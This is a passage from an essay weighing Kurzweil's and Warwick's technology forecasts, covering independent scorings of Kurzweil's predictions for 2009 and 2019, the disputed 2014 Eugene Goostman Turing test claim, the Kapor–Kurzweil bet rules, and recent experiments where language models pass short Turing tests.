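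Other people also make money from the forecasts. In spring 2026 Diamandis advertised a five-hour conversation with Kurzweil, for 100 people at MIT, in a post called *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)… My Mentor*. One question for the day was what the world will look like "when AGI arrives in 2029". Diamandis also mentioned his own new book. The 86% is Kurzweil's own figure for his predictions about 2009. He had already given it to Fortune (2017), so the advertisement does not independently support it.

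A forecaster's stake in a technology is a reason to check the numbers, especially when a business partner repeats them, but it doesn't make the forecasts wrong. Most people who know a technology well have some stake in it, so excluding them would leave very few competent forecasters.

### What can be said for them

Green credited *I, Cyborg* with "a brave attempt" to answer Warwick's critics and said it listed his academic work in almost excruciating detail, but he lost patience again when the book returned to the enslavement of humanity. Both Kurzweil and Warwick had done real engineering. Blind people used Kurzweil's reading machine, and Warwick's research on his nerve implant eventually passed peer review. Britain's Institution of Electrical Engineers gave Warwick an achievement award in 2004, according to *The Ghosts of Christmas Future*, the University of Reading's announcement of a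 lecture he gave.

Forecasting in public also has a value that Colton's committee overlooked. Researchers who refuse to discuss the long-term future avoid embarrassment, but people will get their predictions from someone else. Kurzweil at least put dates in his books, where anyone can still check them. He told Fortune that many futurists borrow ideas from science fiction and have no good method for working out when things will happen. Warwick deserves less credit here because his dates kept changing.

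### Forecasts as religious hope

Why did the claims spread so widely? Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, finds an old religious pattern in popular books on robotics and AI. A scholar of religion, he describes early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought as having three main elements:

- People feel out of place in the world as it is.
- They hope for a new, heavenly world.
- They expect to receive purified bodies in which to live there.

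In the modern version, people are frustrated by their mortal bodies, look forward to a virtual world full of intelligent machines, and expect to live there by having their minds copied into it. The books give this hope the authority of science.

The pattern fits Kurzweil very well but Warwick only partly. Warwick also wants to transform himself, but to prevent a disaster rather than to reach paradise.

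Geraci's evidence in the 2008 article comes from popular science books. His 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, adds interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. Its publisher says he shows that these ideas influenced the US National Science Foundation, which funds research. The books and interviews are good evidence that the resemblance exists and that people hold the hopes he describes. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci makes the stronger claim that these beliefs result from Jewish and Christian ones. The resemblance alone can't establish that, since people with no such tradition may also dislike dying and hope that technology will help.

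The theologian William Grassie, quoted by the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences, calls the singularity movement "a kind of secular religion". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, draws on Geraci and finds the same dream among the successors of Kurzweil and Moravec.

Kurzweil had answered a similar charge in *The Singularity Is Near*, three years before Geraci's article, after the writer George Gilder described his ideas as a substitute for lost religious faith. Kurzweil admitted some similarities but said he had come to his ideas by trying to time his inventions, not by looking for a new faith. This is a fair answer about where his method came from, and a belief can satisfy a religious need and still be true. But it doesn't explain why his ideas appealed so much to millions of readers who didn't share his practical reason for developing them.

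Geraci also objects in *Engineering Prophecies* on grounds that do not depend on religion. He thinks the leap from better email or robot navigation to "godlike machines" is much greater than the champions of such machines admit. Language models have narrowed the gap in intelligence, but they have done little to bring the promised immortality closer.

### Forecasts as tools

Sociologists of technology study how forecasts affect new technologies before anyone can know whether the forecasts are true. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises provide much of the momentum for new technologies, especially before there is a product to sell, when investment has to continue even though the technology's usefulness is unproven. An inventor who persuades others that a technology is coming can attract money and colleagues, whose work then makes it more likely to arrive.

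Researchers in this field formed the Expectations Network in 2002. Its members observed that new fields often depend on visionary claims, and that the early hype often far exceeds the results. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject.

The evidence comes mainly from case studies of particular technologies. A programme for one of the Expectations Network's workshops lists sessions on genomics, nanotechnology, fuel cells and electronics, and Brown has written about cycles of hype and disappointment in biotechnology. None of these cases is about Kurzweil or Warwick, so applying the theory to either man means arguing by analogy.

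The analogy is fairly good. Kurzweil's forecasts brought him students, business partners and a job at Google working on one of the problems he had said machines would solve. Warwick's warnings made his implants sound urgent, which probably helped him find sponsors. The theory also explains why both men kept talking to journalists despite the ridicule, since a forecast can attract allies only if people hear it. But the theory applies equally to forecasts that came true and forecasts that failed, since the internet and fuel cells both had enthusiastic promoters.

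### Coverage after ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, reporters began to treat Kurzweil less as an eccentric and more as someone who had been right early. In May 2026 the Greek newspaper Ta Nea wrote that his talk at a scientific conference in Boston in 2008 had sounded like science fiction to many people, but that his forecast for 2029 now seemed to be coming true "with mathematical precision". The article describes the law of accelerating returns as a doubling of technological power every two decades, whereas Kurzweil's figure for computing in 2001 was a doubling every year.

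TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today*, published this year, is similarly generous. It quotes his 1991 prediction that most software would be intelligent "by the end of this decade" and notes that image recognition and automated decisions are everywhere more than three decades later. It doesn't mention that he meant the 1990s. It also quotes his view that computing would transform these fields as it became cheaper, which has held up much better.

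In July 2026 the Israeli news site Ynet covered Kurzweil's prediction that medicine will defeat ageing by 2032. Gefen (2026) reported in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that scientists were intrigued but "far from convinced".

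## How many of Kurzweil's dated predictions came true?

Published scores for Kurzweil's predictions range from 7%, given by the programmer Dan Luu, to 94%, given by Kurzweil himself. According to the best independent counts, a little under half of his predictions for 2009 came true, and about a quarter of those for 2019. Apart from Luu's, all these scores concern *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book in which Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 as if he were already there.

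### Kurzweil's own count

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 and that it was unfair to single out seven. According to the science journalist John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), Kurzweil considered 89 of the 108 entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partly correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 just wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that they would come true within a few years. Counting those as successes gives 102 out of 108, or 94%.

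In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a recount finished by October, Kurzweil (2010) finds 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He marks 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gives 127 of 147, or 86%, and counting only the first gives 78%. Since January the number of predictions had risen by 39 but the number of successes by only 25, which suggests that dividing the text more finely exposed some mistakes.

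The 86% figure soon spread. Luu cites an article in which Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's partner in Singularity University, called the rate "stunning" and described the 147 as predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s. That description makes Kurzweil's marks for a single year sound like the record of a whole career. AI for Good, a website run by the United Nations' telecommunications agency, also repeats the figure but makes clear that it is Kurzweil's own.

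Some of Kurzweil's verdicts are fair. He had predicted that people would mainly use portable computers, and laptops did overtake desktops in worldwide sales in 2008. Others are very generous:

- He predicted that computers would commonly be part of clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct. His evidence includes jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets.
- He predicted more than a hundred computers in the average household, and marked this essentially correct. The estimate he cites is about 30 per home, plus 30 or more in a car.
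- He predicted that at least half of all transactions would take place online, and marked this correct. Most of his evidence comes from banking, currency trading and automated share dealing, where a program can make thousands of transactions while a person buys a loaf of bread.
- He predicted ten years of continuous economic expansion up to 2009, and marked this correct despite the financial crisis, because he had written "Despite occasional corrections".

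### Armstrong's panels

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on famous AI predictions, wanted an independent count and began with a small one of his own. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, he randomly picked ten of the 63 paragraphs in Kurzweil's chapter on 2009. He judged five of them true or weakly true, four false or weakly false, and one impossible to classify.

Ten paragraphs are enough for a rough test of the 86% claim. Armstrong supposed that each prediction had the same chance, p, of coming true, and that before looking at the evidence every value of p was equally likely. He treated the unclassifiable paragraph as equally likely to be true or false. The probability of each value of p, given his verdicts, is then proportional to

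p⁵(1 − p)⁵ + p⁶(1 − p)⁴

The first term covers the case of five true predictions out of ten, and the second covers six. The average value of p is about 54.5%. Kurzweil's 86% falls at the 99th percentile, so a success rate that high is very unlikely if Armstrong judged the ten paragraphs correctly. Armstrong thought a rate over 50% was excellent for a decade that included the September 11 attacks and a great recession. He objected instead to how badly Kurzweil had assessed himself.

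But Armstrong's verdicts were only one person's opinion, so he recruited volunteers through the discussion site LessWrong and a futurology forum on Reddit. He divided the chapter into 172 statements. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them made a total of 531 assessments, as he reports in the methods post of *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early could not have picked only the easy ones.

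The volunteers marked each statement as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Armstrong told them to accept anything that came true in the United States by the end of 2011, which allowed Kurzweil two extra years. He also told them to read each statement as a person in 1999 would have, not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when he was ambiguous, and not to mark him down for saying something obvious.

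In the results post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong reports that 42% of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". One volunteer judged all 172 statements and supplied about a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight barely changed the results.

Malo Bourgon organised a second count on Youtopia, a site where people earned points for volunteering. About five people made 204 assessments, rating 30% of the statements true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. This count deserves less weight because the judges could choose which statements to assess and weren't told to judge each one separately from its neighbours. But it shows that a different group of judges can move Kurzweil's score by ten points or more.

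In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and a much larger panel. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 assessments, and 24 of them judged every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results:

- True: 12%
- Weakly true: 12%
- Cannot decide: 10%
- Weakly false: 15%
- False: 52%

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding. About two thirds of the assessments went against Kurzweil, and most of those were emphatic. The timing rule was stricter this time. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the assessors to judge whether each statement was true in 2019, with no grace period, and to ignore any effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. The drop from 42% to 24% therefore overstates how much worse Kurzweil did over twenty years than over ten, but two years' grace would hardly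 have closed the gap, because few of the things the panel marked false arrived in 2020 or 2021.

### Luu's 7%

Diamandis had supported the 86% figure with a link to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu found an archived copy of the list from the time of the article, checked it himself, and arrived at 7%.

In this table, "true" includes weakly true and essentially correct predictions. The rest were partly correct or too unclear to judge.

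| Scorer | Year predicted | Predictions judged | Judges | Lateness allowed | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | Himself | A few years | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | Himself | A year or two | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong alone | 2009 | 10 paragraphs | Himself | Two years | 50% | 40% |
| Armstrong's first panel | 2009 | 172 | 9 volunteers | Two years | 42% | 46% |
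| Youtopia | 2009 | 171 | About 5 volunteers | Two years | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's second panel | 2019 | 105 | 34 volunteers | None | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Various | Wikipedia's list | Himself | – | 7% | – |

### Why the scores differ so much

The answer depends partly on what counts as one prediction, and there is no agreed rule for that. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. The United States had no intelligent roads of the kind he meant in 2009 or 2011, and its local roads were conventional. Armstrong's panel treated this as two statements, one false and one true, which gave Kurzweil one out of two. Armstrong had earlier marked the same passage, in his sample of ten, as a single false prediction, which gave Kurzweil none out of one.

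Neither method is obviously wrong. Splitting the passage gives Kurzweil a point for saying that ordinary roads would stay ordinary, which hardly anyone doubted, but keeping it whole gives him no credit for limiting his claim to long-distance roads. A chapter of only such passages would score 50% by one method and 0% by the other, even if the judges agreed on every fact.

Splitting a forecast into many small predictions can also count against the forecaster. If he writes four sentences about a technology that never appears, he gets four predictions wrong instead of one. This lowered Kurzweil's 2019 score, because he had written at length about virtual reality.

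A reader of *Kurzweil's predictions* judged Armstrong's ten paragraphs again but required every part of a paragraph to be basically right. Kurzweil's score fell from 50% to between 10% and 20%. The reader disagreed with Armstrong on some facts, but thought the main difference was that Armstrong rated mostly right paragraphs "weakly true". A strict rule like this can bring a score quite close to Luu's without changing the list of predictions.

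Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's own success rate and the one Armstrong's first panel gave him. Without the "essentially correct" predictions, Kurzweil's figure falls only from 86% to 78%. The panel allowed about as much delay as he did and divided the text about as finely, but found a success rate half as high. Most of the gap must come from how the panel read his words.

### Does "common" mean "available"?

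The biggest disagreements concern words such as "common", "routine" and "most". Rennie's main complaint in IEEE Spectrum is that this kind of wording lets Kurzweil explain away nearly any failure. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would do much of what computers did, it was already true when he said it. The Treo and BlackBerry smartphones had come out in 2002, and some of his listeners probably owned one.

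Kurzweil had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. He defended this by saying that many if not most of the chips then in production were three-dimensional. Rennie replied that they were a niche product, and cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach about 25% of the memory market, and about 6% of the rest, by 2015. In his October report Kurzweil still counted the prediction as true, but narrowed the claim to two kinds of chip, image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. He also quoted a forecast that one leading type would have 6% of the whole chip market by 2015.

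Kurzweil defended his claim about displays in eyeglasses by pointing out that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. Rennie objects that Kurzweil accuses his critics of reading him too literally and then relies on the exact wording himself.

Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil tends to attach a doubtful claim to a safe one. Kurzweil was right that personal computers would come in many shapes and sizes by 2009, but he also predicted that they would be built into rings and earrings. He was right that schools would use more technology, but he added that students would work mainly by voice and stylus while software did the teaching. A judge's rating of such a passage therefore depends heavily on which half the judge remembers.

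Kurzweil's defence is partly convincing. He complains that critics pick out a few failures and ignore everything he got right, and a list of seven mistakes is weak evidence of his success rate. He also thinks it unfair to hold him to today's product categories, since a music player or a phone is a computer even if shops don't sell it as one. And he says critics can be out of date. He recalls that some observers in November 2009 thought accurate dictation on a phone was still far off, and that a month later a dictation app was the most popular free app for the iPhone.

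The first of these points doesn't apply to Armstrong's work, because he picked his ten paragraphs at random and his panels covered the whole chapter. The second helps with some predictions, but a jacket with a phone in its pocket is still not a computer. The third could have affected the panels, whose members were volunteers and not experts on each technology. But when Armstrong compared Kurzweil's report with his own verdicts, he found that Kurzweil had interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Better information about phones would not change that pattern.

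One of Armstrong's readers suggested a test that might settle the matter. Judges who don't know who made a prediction would each see either the original or its opposite, such as "three-dimensional chips are not in common use". If the percentages agreeing with each version, among the judges who saw it, add up to well over 100%, the prediction is worded so loosely that both versions seem true.

Luu's use of Wikipedia's list also contributes to the difference. Wikipedia's editors had no reason to include a remark about local roads staying the same, so their list probably contains more of Kurzweil's bold claims and fewer of his safe ones. The 7% figure is a reasonable warning about the predictions people find exciting enough to repeat, but a poor estimate of how often Kurzweil was right overall.

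### Software, hardware, virtual reality and medicine

Armstrong published the average score for each of the 105 statements about 2019 but didn't total the scores by subject. The judges all agreed that five statements were plainly false, all of them about virtual reality or artificial touch. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so lifelike that a caller might seem to be in the room. He had also expected artificial touch to be fully convincing, and many people to prefer using it for sex even when their partner was nearby.

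The two statements with the best scores were about society. On a scale where 1 is true and 5 is false, the prediction that a human underclass would continue to exist averaged 1.3. The prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did averaged 1.4. Armstrong reasonably thought this a real achievement for 1999.

Kurzweil's medical predictions did badly. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critic's blog post, quotes his forecast that life expectancy would be over one hundred by 2019 and compares it with an actual figure of 78.9 years in the United States, a difference that ambiguous wording can't explain.

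Kurzweil's hardware predictions had mixed results. He predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion calculations per second, for 2009. The fastest machine in 2010 reached about an eighth of that speed, and IBM's Sequoia reached 20 petaflops in 2012. Three years is a small error for a prediction that required such fast growth, though one critic called it laughably wrong. His more specific hardware predictions did worse. He expected that by 2019 carbon nanotube chips would be widespread and electronic memory would have completely replaced spinning disks, but neither had happened by then.

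Kurzweil's predictions about AI software probably did better than the rest. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* who looked through the 2019 predictions thought that he had overestimated the changes in hardware and biology, but that his software forecasts were generally much better. The reader's examples were speech recognition, machine translation in ordinary conversation and glasses that show live captions, all of which had become practical only in the previous few years. The methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect them. This is one person's impression, however, and the ten paragraphs in Armstrong's sample are too few to confirm it. Three of the ten were mainly about language software, and Armstrong marked the reading machines for blind people true, the talking assistants weakly true and the dictation software false.

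Kurzweil knew the speech recognition business well, having developed products himself, but he wrongly predicted that people would dictate most text by 2009. Speech recognition eventually became good enough, but most people kept typing. Kurzweil was better at predicting what software could do than whether people would want to use it.

### Compared with whom?

A score of 42% means little unless we know what someone else would have scored. Armstrong points out that even 30% is far better than chance, since a prediction can be false in many more ways than it can be true. But chance is a very low standard, and almost anyone who followed technology in 1999 would have beaten it.

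Some of Kurzweil's successes required no foresight, only the assumption that nothing would change. For example, he marked himself correct for predicting that the United States would still be the leading economy in 2009, and that a satisfactory artificial sense of touch would not yet be available.

Other predictions look easier or harder than they were if one doesn't know what people believed at the time. Admirers often praise Kurzweil for predicting in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks for information and services. Rennie replies that the French were already doing it. Their government had begun giving out free terminals for the Minitel network in 1981, and by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers. In the United States, about 750,000 customers subscribed to similar services. Rennie is right that the idea wasn't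 original, but a prediction can be correct without being original. In 1987 The New York Times had reported that the vision of an online society had so far proved an illusion in America.

Kurzweil's prediction that China would become a powerful economy started a long argument among Armstrong's readers. One thought it was obvious, since China was already the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999 and growing fast. Another replied that people had once been just as confident about Japan, which then stagnated. Both had a case, but they were arguing in 2013, when they already knew how things had turned out.

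Kurzweil's predictions should be compared with those that other informed people wrote down in 1999 on the same subjects, but nobody seems to have collected a set. One of Armstrong's readers remembered marking in the margins of the book, in high school, which predictions seemed right, but had left the copy at home when going to college. Another suggested using a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future psychically. McMoneagle expected a standard computer in 2008 to have 128 megabytes of memory, which was many times too low. Kurzweil would easily have done better on that question because he knew how quickly memory was growing.

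For a more serious comparison, Luu went through the futurists on Wikipedia's list. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, but several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. He then looked at people with inside knowledge of an industry. The programmer Steve Yegge, who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50%. Luu couldn't score Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders because they hadn't given clear dates, but he thought they had been remarkably accurate about which technologies would matter.

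Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject in depth and learn from their mistakes, while bad ones apply a few big ideas to everything. This is plausible, and it fits Kurzweil's failure with life expectancy, where he applied a pattern from computing to the human body. However, Luu took the futurists from an independent list but chose the insiders from memory because he already believed they had done well. He admits this introduces bias. His study can therefore show how some successful forecasters worked, but not that insiders usually beat futurists.

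His highest score, 100%, went to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly made very cautious predictions and bet against people who had made rash ones. This also shows the problem with ranking people by accuracy, because Caplan's approach is a good way to win bets but would not have led anyone in 1999 to expect talking assistants.

Older forecasts give a rough idea of how accurate such predictions usually are. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred inventions that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes a later panel that scored the list. The panel was pleased with the predictions about lasers and unimpressed by those about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives, but its members disagreed widely on how many of the hundred had come true. Richard Albright, who published the results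 in 2002, reported that about 80% of the predictions on computers and communications were correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Kurzweil's 42% looks rather ordinary by comparison, since so much of his chapter was about computers, though his predictions had only ten years to come true and Kahn and Wiener's had 33.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reviewed the prediction records of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. His review helps counter the idea, which readers might take from Luu, that long-range forecasts are always worthless. It doesn't supply the missing baseline for Kurzweil, because the three writers were answering different questions in different decades.

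### Was Kurzweil right but early?

Kurzweil's admirers often say that he gets the future right and the dates slightly wrong, and he says something similar himself. In a film he made about the singularity, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. In that case he would lose his bet with Mitch Kapor on the test, but he argues that his view of the future would still be essentially correct, because his critics say he is wrong by decades or centuries.

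Several predictions that seemed wrong at the time have since come fully or partly true. The 2019 critic objected that the public had not heard of tiny flying weapons. Since 2022, both sides in the war in Ukraine have used small explosive drones in enormous numbers, although most are closer in size to a large bird than to an insect. Kurzweil also wrote that most computing power in 2019 would go to neural networks and genetic algorithms. Neural networks may well use most of the world's computing power now, but genetic algorithms use very little.

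Kurzweil's prediction about driverless cars is harder to score. He expected them to rely on intelligent highways, while local streets remained conventional. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they started on local streets, and the intelligence is in the car rather than the road.

The delays vary a great deal:

| Prediction | Date given | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
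| A computer beats the world chess champion | 1998 | It did so in 1997 | One year early |
| A 20-petaflop supercomputer | 2009 | IBM built one in 2012 | 3 years |
| Talking assistants routinely answer questions | 2009 | Siri came out as an iPhone app in February 2010, and far better chatbots followed from late 2022 | 1 to about 13 years |
| Intelligent roads for long journeys | 2009 | Not yet | At least 17 years |
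| Fully convincing artificial touch | 2019 | Not yet | At least 7 years |
| Life expectancy over one hundred | 2019 | Still about 79 in the United States | None in sight |

Calling a prediction "right but late" is only an excuse unless a rule limits how late it can be. Without that limit, Kurzweil's score can hardly go down because, as Armstrong noticed, most of the predictions describe things that will stay true once they become true. Almost any list of possible inventions will therefore look better if the judges wait long enough. Some changes are temporary, though. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance by 2019. Both predictions came true in 2020 because of the pandemic, and most pupils later went back to their classrooms.

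Timing is also the skill Kurzweil claims to have, and it was why he began studying trends. Rennie replies that a company that had relied on Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or translating telephones could have been in trouble.

Armstrong's readers discussed two possible rules. Kurzweil might be ten years too optimistic about everything, or things might take twice as long as he expects. Both rules move his predictions for 2009 to 2019, so we can't use those predictions to choose between the rules. His predictions for 2019 move to 2029 under the first rule and 2039 under the second. His 1999 prediction of human-level AI for 2029 moves to 2039 under the first rule and 2059 under the second.

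One reader gave the first rule a 15% chance of being right and the second 25%, which leaves 60% for neither. The ten-year rule looks even less likely now. It requires most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 to be true by 2029. With three years left, average life expectancy is still below a hundred, chips are still made of silicon, and nobody has a convincing artificial sense of touch.

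## Has a machine passed the Turing test?

Language models have passed versions of the Turing test in which the judge has five or fifteen minutes to tell a machine from a person. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet that a machine will pass a much longer version by the end of 2029, and nobody appears to have held that test yet. Warwick announced in 2014 that a program had passed, but he judged it by a figure that Turing never meant as a pass mark.

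### What Turing forecast

Turing's 1950 paper contains both a test and a forecast, which people often confuse. The test is based on a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the players were a man and a woman. The pass mark therefore depends on how well men can imitate women, so finding it requires playing the original game too.

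In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) quote Turing's forecast, made later in his paper, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Machines would therefore deceive at least 30% of judges by around 2000. Turing was predicting how far machines would progress by that date, not setting a pass mark. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass, so he clearly did not think that deceiving 30% of judges would be enough.

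Progress was slower than Turing expected. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that could fool half the judges. The organisers tried conversations lasting 5 to 25 minutes, but no program ever won the medal.

### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, Warwick and his colleagues held a contest at the Royal Society in London. The judges had five minutes to compare a program with a hidden person. The most successful program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. It deceived ten of the thirty judges (33%), and the University of Reading announced the next day that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

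Warwick expected objections and defended the result in his announcement. He said that the event had involved more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, that it had been independently verified, and that the organisers had not set the questions or topics in advance. The last point matters most, because a program can rely on prepared answers if the topic is set in advance.

Kurzweil replied on his website that the persona was itself a restriction, because a judge can't expect a 13-year-old to know much and will attribute clumsy or irrelevant answers to his limited English. Kurzweil also thought that naive judges were easy to fool in five minutes. He had tried the chatbot and was not impressed. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there, it answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. After he told it where he lived,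 it complained that he hadn't.

This conversation wasn't a fair trial, since Kurzweil knew he was talking to a program, but it shows how little the program could do. Kurzweil had an obvious motive to accept the result, since people all over the world were congratulating him on winning his bet, but he told them it was too soon. He had written in *The Singularity Is Near* that premature claims would come first and that informed observers, probably including him, would debunk them.

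The more basic objection, as Temtsin and colleagues point out, is that Warwick's team treated Turing's forecast as a criterion for passing the test. Two thirds of the judges identified the program correctly, which is a poor result for a program supposed to be indistinguishable from a person. The result was also narrow, since one more correct identification would have lowered the program's score to exactly 30%. At most, Warwick could fairly have claimed that Turing's forecast had come true about fourteen years late.

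### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

Kurzweil had agreed to much stricter rules twelve years earlier in a bet with Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur. It was the first public long-term bet registered by the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) reads: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor backs the statement and Kurzweil opposes it. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. If Kurzweil wins, it will go to the Kurzweil Foundation.

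"By 2029" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The detailed rules, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), give Kurzweil the later deadline, so he wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. Under these rules, a committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their nominees, are two of the members and together choose the third. The committee appoints three judges and three *human foils*, the people whom the judges have to tell apart from the computer.

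Each of the three judges spends two hours chatting by text with each of the four candidates, all of whom may lie about their histories. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A full session has at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of interviews. By comparison, the Goostman judges had five minutes to divide between two candidates.

At the end of a trial, each judge labels every candidate human or machine. The judge also ranks the candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

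- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank is equal to or higher than the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The median is the middle one of the three ranks a candidate receives. Suppose that the foils are Ann, Ben and Carol, and that the judges give these ranks:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
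| Ann | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose also that the first two judges label the computer human and the third labels it a machine. The computer meets the first condition because it fooled two judges. It also meets the second, because its median rank of 2 equals Ben's and is higher than Carol's. It therefore passes, even though the third judge identified it correctly and ranked it last.

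If Judge 2 still labels the computer human but finds it slightly less convincing than Carol, their two ranks swap. The computer's ranks become 3, 1 and 1, with a median of 1, while Carol's median rises to 2. All three foils are now ahead of the computer, so it fails. The second condition excludes a machine that passes as human but always seems the least human of the group. This condition is closer to Turing's own standard than the 30% figure is, because it compares the machine with people doing the same job.

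Luck would still play a large part. If a machine were so good that the judges could only guess, and each judge labeled just one candidate a machine, each would have a three in four chance of missing the computer. The chance that at least two would miss it is 27/32, or 84%, so even a perfect imitator would fail about one trial in six on the first condition alone. A weaker machine that fooled each judge half the time would meet that condition in half of its trials. Repeating the trial would help only if everyone knew how to combine the results. The general rules don't specify whether the computer must pass all of its trials, most of them or just one, so the committee would have to decide.

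It may also be hard to find people to take part in the test. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, including by an external computer. A strict reading could now exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot at work. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change a rule that turns out to be unfair or impossible to follow, so this needn't stop the test.

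### Kapor's argument from experience

Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score in a university entrance exam or winning *Jeopardy!*, since he thought these depended on recalling facts. He did not think one could survive questions from a clever judge about what it is like to be a person. In his statement for *Bet 1* he argues roughly as follows:

1. A judge may ask about anything in human experience, including the body, the senses and the emotions.
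2. People learn about these things mainly by living through them, and most of what they learn is *tacit*, meaning that they can't fully put it into words.
3. Tacit knowledge is not in books, so a machine can't get it by reading.
4. A machine has no body or feelings from which to get it directly.
5. A judge who asks about such experiences will therefore expose the machine.

Kurzweil replies that a judge in a text conversation can change subjects quickly and touch on every part of human life, so he thinks only a machine with human-level intelligence could pass. He accepts that the machine would have to make up a human past, and even thinks this makes its task harder than that of the human foils, because most people could not invent a wholly convincing life story. But he expected that reverse engineering the brain and wide reading would make a machine capable of it.

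To win his bet, Kurzweil needs a machine that writes about experiences as people do, even if it has had none. Searle would deny that such a machine understood what it was writing, but the bet doesn't require understanding in his sense.

The third step of Kapor's argument now looks doubtful. People may be unable to put all of their experience into words, but they have written an enormous amount about love, illness and the weather, and a machine trained on that writing can produce more like it. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that judges' questions about human experiences and the weather were among the least effective at exposing the machine.

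Some evidence supports Kapor, however. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Their specialist knowledge makes climbers closer than the average judge to the determined expert Kapor had in mind.

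### Experiments on language models

Jones and Bergen, who first circulated their main result in 2025, recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 paid online workers. In each game, a judge had up to five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to choose which was the person. Everyone played eight games, four as the judge and four as the hidden person. The final analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

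OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best. The experimenters told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and the judges chose it as the human in 73% of games. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same persona, while GPT-4.5 reached only 36% without it. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o without a persona.

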